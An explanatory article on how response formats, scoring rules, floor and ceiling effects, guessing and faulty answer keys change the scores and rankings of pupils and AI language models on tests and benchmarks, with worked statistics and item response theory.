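# How Test Format Changes Who Ranks Highest: Floor and Ceiling Effects in Tests of People and AI Models

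## Response formats, scores and rankings

A question's response format is the form its answer must take. An examiner can list possible answers to choose from, leave a blank line, or ask for a page of explanation and mark it point by point. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple choice in 1916 as a faster and more objective alternative to marking essays. Educational psychologists have documented the weaknesses of multiple choice ever since. People who test language models, the AI systems that produce text, must now choose a format too. Changing the format usually changes everyone's score, and sometimes it also changes who ranks first.

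Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave eleven language models questions about long passages from a reading test called QuALITY. With the usual four options per question, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 76.6% correctly and Google's much smaller Gemma 3 12B answered 73.1%. The researchers then took groups of five questions about the same passage, mixed all twenty options into one list, and had the models choose each question's answer from that list. In this format, Gemma scored 58.3% and gpt-oss-120b scored 56.2%, although the passages, questions and correct answers were the same. Rebuilding the groups with another random seed moved scores by up to three points, and the researchers do not interpret smaller differences. Gemma's 2.1-point lead is therefore only weak evidence that it overtook gpt-oss-120b, though the results are decent evidence that gpt-oss-120b's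 narrow lead disappeared.

Cases like this raise the questions of when a format hides differences in ability by giving test-takers the same score, when it reverses their order, and which format an examiner or an evaluator of AI systems should choose for each purpose. These questions are hard to answer because a change in results may have a simpler explanation. The new format may be harder for everyone, or test-takers with close scores can swap ranks by chance.

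### One question in five formats

Take a question from school arithmetic: what is 1/2 + 1/3? The answer is 5/6.

| Format | What the pupil sees | What earns full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, four options | What is 1/2 + 1/3? A. 2/5, B. 5/6, C. 1/6, D. 2/6 | Picking B |
| Multiple choice, ten options | The same question with 2/5, 5/6, 1/6, 2/6, 1/5, 3/6, 3/5, 4/6, 5/12 and 6/5 | Picking 5/6 |
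| Multiple response | Which of these equal 1/2 + 1/3? Select all that do. A. 10/12, B. 2/5, C. 5/6, D. 15/18, E. 2/6 | Selecting A, C and D, and nothing else |
| Short open answer | What is 1/2 + 1/3? | Writing 5/6 or an equal number |
| Long answer with a rubric | Work out 1/2 + 1/3, show your steps, and explain why 2/5 cannot be right. | Four points: a common denominator, both fractions converted, the correct sum, a sound reason against 2/5 |

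In a multiple-choice question, the pupil picks exactly one option. In a multiple-response question, the pupil must select all the correct statements or options and no others. An open answer, also called a constructed response or free response, is one the pupil produces without seeing options. A rubric lists what a marker looks for and the points for each item.

The wrong options, or distractors, come from mistakes pupils plausibly make. Adding the numerators and denominators separately gives 2/5, multiplying the fractions gives 1/6, and finding the common denominator but forgetting to convert the numerators gives 2/6.

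Suppose one pupil cannot add fractions but sees that the sum must be more than a half. On the four-option version the pupil can answer correctly, because only 5/6 is more than a half. On the ten-option version 3/5, 4/6 and 6/5 are also more than a half, so the pupil has a one-in-four chance of guessing right. The insight earns nothing on the blank line and one point out of four under the rubric, for explaining what is wrong with 2/5. A classmate knows the method but slips at the last step and gets 4/6. With four options the classmate sees that 4/6 is not listed, checks the sum and corrects it. With ten options 4/6 is listed, so the classmate picks it and scores nothing. The same mistake scores nothing on the blank line but still earns three points under the rubric. The ten-option question therefore puts the first pupil slightly ahead on average, while the rubric puts the classmate well ahead.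 One question is not enough to rank the two pupils, but there is nothing unusual about how the format changes their order here.

How test-takers answer and how their answers are marked are separate choices. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies school marking schemes to language models, calls the combination a "scoring scheme". It consists of a response mode, which is how test-takers must reply, and a scoring rule, which is how replies are turned into points. The usual rule for multiple choice gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Negative marking also gives one point for a right answer, but it deducts 1/(n − 1) of a point for a wrong one, where n is the number of options, and lets the pupil abstain for zero points. With four options the penalty is a third of a point, so a blind guess earns 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 on average. Under the usual rule the same guess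 earns a quarter of a point on average, which is why a four-option test has a chance floor of 25%.

Multiple-response questions show the same separation. Suppose a pupil selects two correct answers, 10/12 and 5/6, but overlooks a third, 15/18. The pupil has judged four of the five options correctly, which earns 80% if each option is marked separately but zero under all-correct scoring, which gives credit only if every part of the answer is right.

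### Ability, score and rank

Ability is what a test-taker can do, in this case add fractions, and nobody observes it directly. A score is the number a test-taker gets on a particular test, with a particular format and scoring rule. A rank is where that score places among other test-takers' scores.

People usually read a league table of language models to choose one, and for that the order is enough. If a new format lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same and so does the choice. Chandak and colleagues likewise consider exact accuracy on public leaderboards perhaps less important than how models rank. They also grant that a flawed test could in principle mismeasure every model's ability and still rank any two models correctly.

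Safety evaluators often need to know a model's absolute score, because they may be asking whether it can do a dangerous task at all or whether it does the task as well as a trained person. Suppose an evaluator sets a threshold of 60%, and switching from four-option questions to open answers lowers every score by fifteen points. The ranking stays the same, but a model that scored 70% now scores 55% and falls below the threshold. Unless the evaluator adjusts the threshold for the new format, the verdict on that model depends on which format the test uses.

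*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) draws a similar contrast. Sensitivity to format may affect only a model's place on a leaderboard in a capability assessment, but in a safety evaluation it may change the conclusion, such as whether a model shows social bias. This division is probably too simple, because a capability test can also feed a safety decision, as in the example of the 60% line. The level of the score then matters as much as it does in any safety test.

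### Matched items

If pupils do better on a multiple-choice history test than on an open-answer mathematics test, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the format. A fair comparison needs matched, or stem-equivalent, items, which are the same questions in two or more formats with the wording otherwise unchanged. In the table above, the two multiple-choice versions and the short open answer are matched. The multiple-response version also requires the pupil to see that 15/18 equals 5/6, and the long answer requires an explanation. Both test a little more than addition, so a lower score on them could come from the format, the extra demand or both.

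In *Open-Ended Versus Multiple-Choice Response Formats*, Birenbaum and Tatsuoka compared the two formats using matched tests of 38 fraction-addition questions. They gave the open-ended version to 148 eighth-graders and the multiple-choice version, with five distractors per question, to another 137 at the same school. They chose the distractors by counting the mistakes pupils made on an open-ended version in a pilot study. This matters because absurd wrong options would have made the multiple-choice version easy for reasons that have little to do with choosing an answer rather than producing one.

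In their design, each pupil took only one version, and the two groups came from consecutive school years. Such data can show whether the groups differ on average or make different kinds of mistakes, but not whether any one pupil would have changed rank. Testing that requires everyone to take both versions. Memory and practice can then affect people's scores, so examiners have to spread out the sittings or vary the order of the formats. Language models are easier to test this way because a tester can start each run with no trace of the previous one.

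Many multiple-choice questions have no matched open version. Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024), in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, contrast a question about the value of a short programming expression, which makes sense without options, with "Which of the following statements is true?", which does not. They used a language model to help screen 41,955 multiple-choice questions from nine datasets and kept 23,839 as suitable for open answers. Chandak and colleagues had people check a stricter condition, that each question be specific enough to answer without options and have only one correct answer, apart from differences in phrasing. This removed more than half of their questions and left a larger share on science and mathematics. A comparison on matched items therefore holds for the questions that pass such a filter, which may not resemble the full test. The multiple-choice scores have to come from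 those same questions.

### How a language model takes a test

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, called the prompt, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, the company behind that ranking, uses this process to explain two ways of getting an answer from a model. The tester can compare the probabilities of the possible answers, or let the model write and then examine the text.

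Most of the practical work is in the set-up around the model. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, divides a test into a dataset of questions, a solver that answers them, and a scorer that grades the answers. A run on the fraction question would go roughly as follows.

1. The solver assembles the prompt from an instruction, the question and, for multiple choice, the lettered options. It may shuffle the options and adjust the answer key to match. Testers sometimes put solved examples in front, so that the model has a pattern to follow.
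2. The model replies. Depending on the set-up, it writes out its reasoning first or gives the answer straight away. Eltahir and colleagues had their models answer directly, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting where the model allowed it, and they note that absolute scores therefore sit below those in the developers' own reports.
3. A program extracts the answer. In one of Inspect's examples, the prompt tells the model to end with a line that starts with "ANSWER:", and the program searches the reply for that line. A reply without it counts as incorrect, even if 5/6 stands plainly in the middle of the text.
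4. The scorer compares the extracted answer with the reference. For multiple choice it checks a letter, and UK AISI also provides for questions with several correct letters. Open answers are more awkward, since "five sixths" and 10/12 are right too. Here a second language model can compare the reply with the reference answer, a method known as answer matching.

Scoring can introduce problems that a school would not accept. In Inspect's standard model-graded scorer, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester names another grader.

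Multiple-choice tests can also differ in how the model is prompted and how its answer is extracted. Hugging Face compared three programs for MMLU, a test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. The original program chose whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. The version in Stanford's HELM, a collection of tests, required the model to produce the right letter as text. The third, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both letter and wording. If the model's most probable next word is "Zygote", the original program can still award the point, provided that the right letter is more probable than the other three, but HELM's program awards none. Stanford CRFM's later evaluation, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), still used written letters and standardised the prompts, giving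 every model the same five solved examples per subject. Even a comparison on matched items can therefore be misleading if the prompt or the extraction method changes along with the format.

### How far two rankings agree

A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how far two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Two versions are common, Spearman's rho (ρ) and Kendall's tau (τ). Suppose five pupils take a test in two formats, with these invented scores:

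| Pupil | Multiple choice | Rank | Open answer | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 88 | 1 | 64 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 85 | 2 | 69 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 74 | 3 | 55 | 3 | 0 |
| Dev | 66 | 4 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Eva | 52 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rho is calculated from the difference d between each pupil's two ranks. With n pupils and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)). Here n = 5 and the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

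Kendall's tau instead compares the order of each pair of pupils, and five pupils form ten pairs. Nine pairs have the same order in both formats and only Ana and Ben trade places, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. If only Ana and Eva had swapped, trading first and last place while the others kept their ranks, rho would have fallen to −0.6 and tau to −0.4.

Both coefficients for the swap between Ana and Ben are high, even though it changed who ranks first. A swap between Dev and Eva would have given the same coefficients, because neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the table. A swap between neighbours also lowers the coefficients less when there are more test-takers. *Check The Scoreboard* uses Spearman's rho to compare rankings of 31 models, and with that many, one such swap would give a rho of 0.9996.

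Similarly, on QuALITY, gpt-oss-120b fell from seventh to ninth place among the eleven models, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B each moved up one. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, which gives a rho of 0.97, the figure that Eltahir and colleagues report. Rho doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between scores. These three models finished within about two points of each other on the pooled version, a gap the researchers considered too small to interpret.

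## Floor and ceiling effects, and how format moves them

Test-takers can get similar scores because they are about equally able, or because the test can't measure the difference between them. If a ten-year-old and a mathematics professor take a test of single-digit addition, both will score close to 100%, and nobody could tell from the scores who knows more mathematics. This is a ceiling effect, the loss of differences between test-takers whose scores crowd at the top of the test's range. A floor effect is the same loss at the bottom. On a university topology exam, the ten-year-old and a fifteen-year-old who is good at algebra would both score close to zero.

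Both effects depend on who takes the test. The addition test would rank six-year-olds well, and the topology exam would rank mathematics students.

### Other reasons for high, low or similar scores

The average score alone may not show whether a test has a ceiling effect. If a class averages 88% with scores spread evenly from 78% to 98%, the test still ranks the pupils. In another class, half the pupils may score 100% and the other half about 10%. The average is only 55%, but the test has a ceiling effect because it cannot rank the pupils who scored 100%.

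Scores may also be close together because the group has a narrow range of ability. If five models all score between 60% and 62%, they are probably about equally good, since a better model could have scored 80% and a worse one 40%. If they all score between 97% and 99%, it is harder to tell whether they are equally good, so a tester can give them harder questions of the same kind. If gaps open up, the first test was too easy to show them. If the scores stay together, the models are probably similar. This check is not conclusive, because harder questions may also require a somewhat different ability.

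People often say that a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has "saturated". Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use the word for benchmarks on which the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below any ceiling, they call it stagnation. Saturation in this sense is a ceiling effect for the best models of the day, and the benchmark may still separate weaker models well. Reaching the human score isn't enough for saturation, because models can pass it and still differ in score.

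### Zero floor and chance floor

Someone who knows nothing scores about zero on open questions. On multiple-choice questions the same person scores at the chance floor, on average. Let K be the share of questions whose answer a test-taker knows, and k the number of options. If the test-taker answers those questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, the expected score is

p = K + (1 − K)/k

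On a four-option test, people who guess at random when they don't know an answer score on average 25% if they know nothing, 62.5% if they know half the answers, and 100% if they know them all. Guessing therefore limits average scores to the top three quarters of the scale, which shrinks the average gap between any two test-takers by a quarter.

Guessing also adds noise. Suppose one model knows 20% of the answers on a 200-question test and another knows 30%. On average, they score 20% and 30% with open answers, and 40% and 47.5% when they can guess among four options. The standard error of a score p on n questions, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With open answers, the gap is 10 points and its standard error is 4.3 points, so the gap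 is 2.3 standard errors wide. Under a normal approximation, the weaker model then scores higher in about 1% of runs. With four options, the gap shrinks to 7.5 points and its standard error rises to 4.9 points, so the weaker model scores higher in about 6.5% of runs.

| Format | Model that knows 20% | Model that knows 30% | Gap in points | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 20% | 30% | 10 | 1% |
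| Ten options | 28% | 37% | 9 | 3% |
| Four options | 40% | 47.5% | 7.5 | 6.5% |
| Two options | 60% | 65% | 5 | 15% |

A four-option test would need about 470 questions to order these two models as reliably as 200 open questions do.

Correcting scores for guessing makes them easier to interpret but doesn't make the test any better at ranking. Solving the formula for K gives K = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), which turns 40% and 47.5% back into 20% and 30%. But the correction multiplies the chance deviations by the same factor as the gap, so the order is still wrong in 6.5% of runs. Negative marking has exactly the same effect if nobody abstains.

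A single score near the chance floor is also hard to interpret. On 200 four-option questions, about 95% of blind guessers score between 19% and 31%. A model that scores 30% may be guessing on every question, or it may be able to answer 7% of them, or somewhat more, without guessing.

All this assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or has no idea. Real test-takers often know enough to rule out some options, like the pupil who saw that 1/2 + 1/3 must be more than a half. Others have a misconception that leads them to a distractor, and they can score below the chance floor. Partial knowledge can make multiple choice the better format for comparing test-takers near the bottom. Suppose two models cannot produce a single answer on a very hard test, but one of them can rule out two of the four options on every question. Both would score zero with open answers, but with multiple choice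 that model would score about 50% by guessing among the remaining options, and the other about 25%. Whether that difference should count depends on what the test is for.

### Item response curves and information

K is a single number for a whole test. Item response theory works at the level of the question, or item. It gives the probability of a right answer as a function of the test-taker's ability, θ (theta). In tests of people, the scale of θ usually has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The three-parameter curve is

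P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which the curve is steepest, and the discrimination a determines how steep it is there. The lower limit c is the probability of success for someone with very low ability, which is about zero for an open question and 0.25 for blind guessing among four options. The curve is the guessing formula with c in place of 1/k and 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))) in place of the probability of knowing the answer.

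A question separates two test-takers well if the curve rises steeply between their abilities. With c = 0.25 the curve only has to climb from 0.25 to 1, so its slope is a quarter lower at every ability. What matters for ranking is how the slope compares with the noise in a right-or-wrong answer, which has a variance of P(1 − P). The standard measure, Fisher information, is

I(θ) = slope² / (P(1 − P))

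The information from separate questions adds up to a total, I, and the standard error of an ability estimate is 1/√I, so four times the information halves the error. The table below compares an open question with a four-option question, both with a = 1 and b = 0.

| Ability θ | Open: chance of success | Open: information | Four options: chance of success | Four options: information | Share of information left |
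|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.045 | 29% | 0.006 | 12% |
| −2 | 12% | 0.105 | 34% | 0.028 | 26% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 63% | 0.150 | 60% |
| +2 | 88% | 0.105 | 91% | 0.076 | 73% |

The share of information left is (P − c)/P, which approaches zero as ability falls and never exceeds 75%. Answer options therefore reduce information at every ability level, but by far the most at the lower end. Weak test-takers get nearly all open questions wrong, so there is little noise and each right answer stands out, whereas with options most of their right answers are lucky guesses.

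The table keeps a and b the same in both formats, but seeing the options can make a question easier or change how steeply success rises with ability. A question that is too hard for a group as an open question may be about right for it with options, and the gain from this better match can outweigh the loss from guessing. A format can also have a floor well below 25%, for example if test-takers must select every correct statement or get a whole group of questions right.

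### Ceilings below 100%

Many tests have a ceiling below 100% because the answer key is wrong for some questions. A test-taker who answers one of those questions correctly loses the point, so if the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, someone who makes no mistakes scores 95%.

Suppose a test has 198 questions, the answer key is wrong for 5% of them, and two models answer 97% and 99% of questions correctly. Ignoring the rare cases where a wrong answer matches a wrong key, their expected scores are 0.95 × 97% = 92.15% and 0.95 × 99% = 94.05%. The stronger model makes a third as many mistakes, but it loses about 6 points and the weaker one about 8, because wrong keys account for 5 of the lost points in both cases. If the two scores are independent, the gap of 1.9 points has a standard error of 2.5 points. The order is therefore wrong in about 23% of runs, counting half of the exact ties as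 wrong. With correct keys, it would be wrong in about 8%.

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 four-option science questions at graduate level. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived the benchmark as saturated on its results page, *GPQA Diamond*. As of 1 September 2026, the top three scores there were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, all within one and a half questions of each other.

Nobody knows exactly where the ceiling of this benchmark lies. The website labindex reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that about 8% of the questions, or about 16, may be invalid. The leading model missed only nine, so either fewer than 16 keys are wrong or the model matched some of the wrong ones. Some invalid questions may only be ambiguous, and a model can still choose the keyed answer to those. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three suspicious GPQA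 Diamond questions, which found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. The paper also warns that when several models agree on an answer other than the key, this doesn't prove the key wrong, since the models may share a gap in knowledge.

Item response curves can help find wrong answer keys on a larger scale. When a question's key is wrong, more able test-takers tend to be marked wrong, and success stops rising with ability. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used these curves to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others.

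The share of faulty answers in a test's answer key can be much larger than 5%. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard questions. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, judged about 29% of its chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. If correct answers to all of these questions were marked wrong, a perfect model would score about 71% on that part of the test.

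Wrong answer keys can also lead people to overlook models' real mistakes, because when every good model stops at about 95%, people may blame the keys for the remaining errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguities. The leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems on the cleaned questions.

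### Comparing models question by question

The error rates of 1%, 6.5% and 23% all treat the two scores as independent, as if each model had drawn its own questions. Usually both models answer the same ones. A tester can then take the difference between them on each question and calculate the standard error from those differences. The variance of the gap becomes

(Var₁ + Var₂ − 2 × Cov) / n

where Var₁ and Var₂ are the variances of the two models' marks on single questions and Cov is their covariance. The covariance is positive if the models tend to find the same questions hard. Since this is common even for unrelated models, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the lower variance "free" and recommends the paired comparison wherever it is practicable.

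Pairing removes the noise from the choice of questions but not the noise from guessing. In the floor example, suppose the stronger model knows everything the weaker one knows, plus another 10% of the answers. With open answers, the weaker model can then never score higher. With four options, the two models still guess separately on the 70% of questions that neither knows, and this puts them in the wrong order in about 3% of runs. Relative to open answers, multiple choice therefore does even worse with pairing than without it.

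In the ceiling example, pairing mostly solves the problem of wrong keys. Both models are marked wrong on the same ten questions, so the comparison rests on the other 188. If the models' mistakes on those are independent, the stronger model alone gets about six right on average, and the weaker model alone gets about two. The order comes out wrong in about 8% of runs, almost the same as on a test with correct keys. Wrong keys therefore do most harm when people interpret an absolute score, for example by reading 94% as "it still fails one question in seventeen", or when they compare models that took different versions of a test.

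An important exception is a model that has learned some of the wrong keys, for instance because the benchmark was in its training data. In the example, the weaker model would score higher on average if it reproduced four of the ten wrong keys, and pairing would not reveal the problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports a possible case among reward models, which judge other models' answers. One agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that the audit detected, while its peers agreed with 38%.

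A paired comparison still needs enough questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, estimates how many are needed to detect a given gap, and its simulation lets the tester set how strongly the two models' results are correlated. When several questions share a passage, as in the QuALITY reading test, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses ways to include this dependence in the standard error.

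### Precision by format in tests of children

The curves predict that multiple-choice questions should measure weak test-takers worst. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*, offer a way to check this in two large international tests of fourth-graders, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics. Both tests mix four-option questions with open ones. Schult and Sparfeldt calculated how much information each type of question provides at each level of ability. They used the official item parameters, which came from the answers of 119,413 children in PIRLS 2006 and 160,922 in TIMSS 2007.

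In reading, multiple choice was more precise for children within about one standard deviation of the average, and open answers were more precise for those at least two standard deviations above or below it. Across abilities from −3 to 3, the two formats provided almost the same total information (a ratio of 0.99). From −2 to 2, which includes more than 95% of the children, multiple choice provided 15% more. In mathematics, multiple choice was more precise only for abilities between 0.1 and 1.8. It provided 15% less total information than open answers from −3 to 3, and 10% less from −2 to 2.

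Guessing may explain why open questions did better among weak pupils, but it fits the rest of the pattern less well. If the questions were otherwise identical, offering options should reduce information at every level, and least at the top, so multiple choice should never measure better in the middle. But the questions were not matched. The open questions varied more in difficulty, with a variance 1.6 times as large in reading and 1.7 times as large in mathematics. In any format, a set with more very easy and very hard questions will measure better at both ends. Schult and Sparfeldt suspect that the tests lacked very easy and very hard multiple-choice questions that discriminate well. In reading, more than half of the open questions also allowed partial credit, which can provide more information than a right-or-wrong mark. The study is therefore good evidence of how precise these two tests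 are, but only weak evidence of what changing the format of the same questions would do.

The differences hardly mattered for predicting school grades. Among the German children in each study, scores from both formats correlated with grades at about 0.5, and the two correlations differed by at most 0.02. The effect was somewhat larger among the best quarter of readers, for whom adding open questions to a multiple-choice test, instead of more multiple-choice questions, raised the correlation by 0.06.

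A pupil can answer many multiple-choice questions in the time it takes to write one essay. Schult and Sparfeldt cite an earlier study of an advanced chemistry exam for school students, in which multiple choice gave 8 to 19 times as much information per minute as the open questions. Comparisons per question, like the one in the table of curves, don't account for time.

### What fitted curves show about AI benchmarks

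Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted item response curves to the answers of 12 language models on 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. They used a small neural network for the fitting and added a fourth parameter, an upper limit d:

P(θ) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If d is 0.9, even the ablest model fails the question one time in ten. They also calculated how steep each curve still is at the ability of the best model, which indicates how much room the question leaves for telling better models apart. These are the averages for nine of the benchmarks:

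| Benchmark | Format | Lower limit c | Upper limit d | Slope at the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (school science) | Multiple choice | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.0041 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | Multiple choice | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.0047 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | Multiple choice | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.0067 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.0142 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Open | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.0038 |
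| HumanEval (programming) | Open | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.0046 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Open | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.0054 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short facts) | Open | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.0089 |
| TheoremQA (applying theorems) | Open | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0145 |

The three easier multiple-choice benchmarks have lower limits close to the expected 0.25, and most of the open-ended ones have much lower limits. But GSM8K and HumanEval are at about 0.15 even though they have no answer options, so the lower limit, c, evidently reflects more than guessing. Zhou and colleagues consider unusually high values a possible sign that models saw a question in training. Their example is a four-option psychology question that has a lower limit of 0.75 and whose text is publicly available online.

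Later results contradict the upper limit of 0.64 for GPQA Diamond. That limit implies that no model could average more than 64%, but the best now exceed 95%. Zhou and colleagues took low upper limits as a sign of flawed questions. However, a fit to only 12 models can hardly distinguish a flawed question from one that was too hard for all of them. The other upper limits deserve the same caution, and evaluators have to check the answer keys directly to find out how many are wrong.

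The last column suggests that difficulty matters more than format at the top of the score range. TheoremQA, which is open-answer, and GPQA Diamond, which is multiple choice, leave the most room for higher scores. GSM8K leaves the least, even though it is also open-answer.

Zhou and colleagues also used the curves to select questions, and their results show why a steep slope is not enough. When they ranked only the stronger models on the 400 questions with the highest discrimination, the scores had practically no variance. Those questions were steep at a lower level of ability, so they only separated weak models from strong ones. Selecting by information worked better, since it counts the slope at the ability level of the models being ranked. With 1,000 such questions, Kendall's τ with a ranking from people's preferences was 0.90, compared with 0.24 for the full set. The exact figures shouldn't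 carry much weight, because the comparison involved only a handful of models and people's preferences are not the same as ability.

### Do open-answer benchmarks saturate more slowly?

If answer options raise scores, multiple-choice benchmarks might reach their ceiling sooner. Akhtar and colleagues tested this hypothesis, among others, on 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam, with 11.4 points between first and fifth, had an index of 0.22.

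Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so the 500 questions of MATH-500 count as about 22. With all 500, the benchmark's index would be about 0.14. In their sensitivity check, this change left the order of the benchmarks largely intact (Spearman's rho of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The comparison between groups of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the count of saturated ones.

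A high index can also reflect stagnation rather than saturation, because the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench's index was 0.99, even higher than MATH-500's, although its top models were clustered at about 79%.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed formats, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open answers. Age doesn't explain this result, since the two groups were of similar age. Format also had no reliable link with saturation in a regression that controlled for age, size and several other properties. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, but the effect of size is partly built into the saturation index, which includes the number of questions.

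This is decent evidence that asking for open answers is not enough to keep a benchmark useful for longer. It is weaker evidence of how format affects a given set of questions, because the open and closed benchmarks differ in subject and difficulty. A developer can write easy open questions or very hard multiple-choice ones. The index also covers only the top five models, while guessing distorts the scores of weak models most. A benchmark with four options could appear no more saturated than an open one and still be much worse at ranking weak models.

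## When a change of format reverses a ranking

Floor and ceiling effects can make unequal test-takers look equal. A change of format can also reverse a ranking, so that one test-taker scores higher than another in one format and lower in the other. This should happen only by luck if every test-taker has a certain amount of the ability being tested, and more ability brings a higher score in any sensible format. Whoever has more ability would then come out ahead in every format, and changing the format could only widen or narrow the gaps between scores.

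If expected scores in two formats both rise with the same ability, changing the format can't reverse a ranking by expected score. Let f(θ) and g(θ) be the expected scores of someone with ability θ in the two formats, meaning their average scores over many repetitions. If θ₁ > θ₂, then f(θ₁) > f(θ₂) and g(θ₁) > g(θ₂). Where a format has a floor or ceiling, its curve is flat, so test-takers tie there but don't trade places.

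*Assumptions and properties of two-level nonparametric item response theory models* lists three assumptions from test theory: there is a single ability, the chance of success on each question rises with it, and among people of equal ability, success on one question is unrelated to success on another. Under these assumptions, the number of right answers ranks people by ability, apart from luck, whatever the exact shape of the curves relating ability to the chance of success.

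### Where the premises can fail

Treating a test as a measure of one ability is usually a simplification. A model can be good at the law questions in MMLU and poor at the physics ones. The argument also uses the same f for everyone, which assumes that two people who are equally good at fractions have the same expected score on a multiple-choice test of fractions. That assumption fails if one of them has never seen an answer sheet. Whether different formats measure the same ability in people is an empirical question, discussed in the next section.

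The premise that scores rise with ability can fail on single questions. In the ten-option version of 1/2 + 1/3, a pupil who guesses blindly is right one time in ten. A pupil who finds the common denominator but always forgets to convert the numerators gets 2/6, which is one of the options, and is never right. Success on this question therefore falls with ability before it rises. Over a whole test, other questions usually outweigh questions like this one, so this premise is the safer of the two.

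### Correcting for guessing

Correcting scores for guessing is a change that fits the argument perfectly, as long as nobody leaves a question blank. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the corrected score as

FS = R − W/(C − 1)

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. If everyone answers all N questions, then W = N − R, and the formula becomes

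FS = (C × R − N)/(C − 1)

C and N are the same for everyone, so each extra right answer raises the corrected score by the same amount, C/(C − 1), which is 4/3 of a point with four options. The correction therefore doesn't change the ranking.

When pupils leave questions blank, two pupils with equally many right answers can have different numbers of wrong ones, so the correction for guessing can change who ranks higher. Suppose a test has 40 four-option questions. Finn knows 20 answers and leaves the rest blank. Grace knows 16, guesses on the other 24 and gets 6 of them right. Grace has more right answers, 22 against 20, but the correction deducts a third of a point for each of her 18 wrong answers, which puts Finn ahead by 20 to 16.

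In this case the correction puts the two pupils back in order of knowledge, but it can also distort a ranking. Frary describes someone who can rule out one wrong option on each of 15 four-option questions. By guessing among the remaining three, this person gets 5 right and 10 wrong on average and gains 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔ points. Someone with the same knowledge who cautiously leaves all 15 blank gains nothing. With misconceptions, guessing can lower the score instead. A pupil who rules out the right option on all 15 questions and guesses among the others loses five points, while a timid pupil with the same misconceptions who leaves them blank loses none.

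Partial knowledge is probably common. According to Frary, several studies found that people who went back to questions they had left blank did better than chance on them. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible" that people either know an answer or guess at random, although he favoured the correction on a different assumption. If a tester deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, the ranking of language models also depends partly on how readily each one declines to answer.

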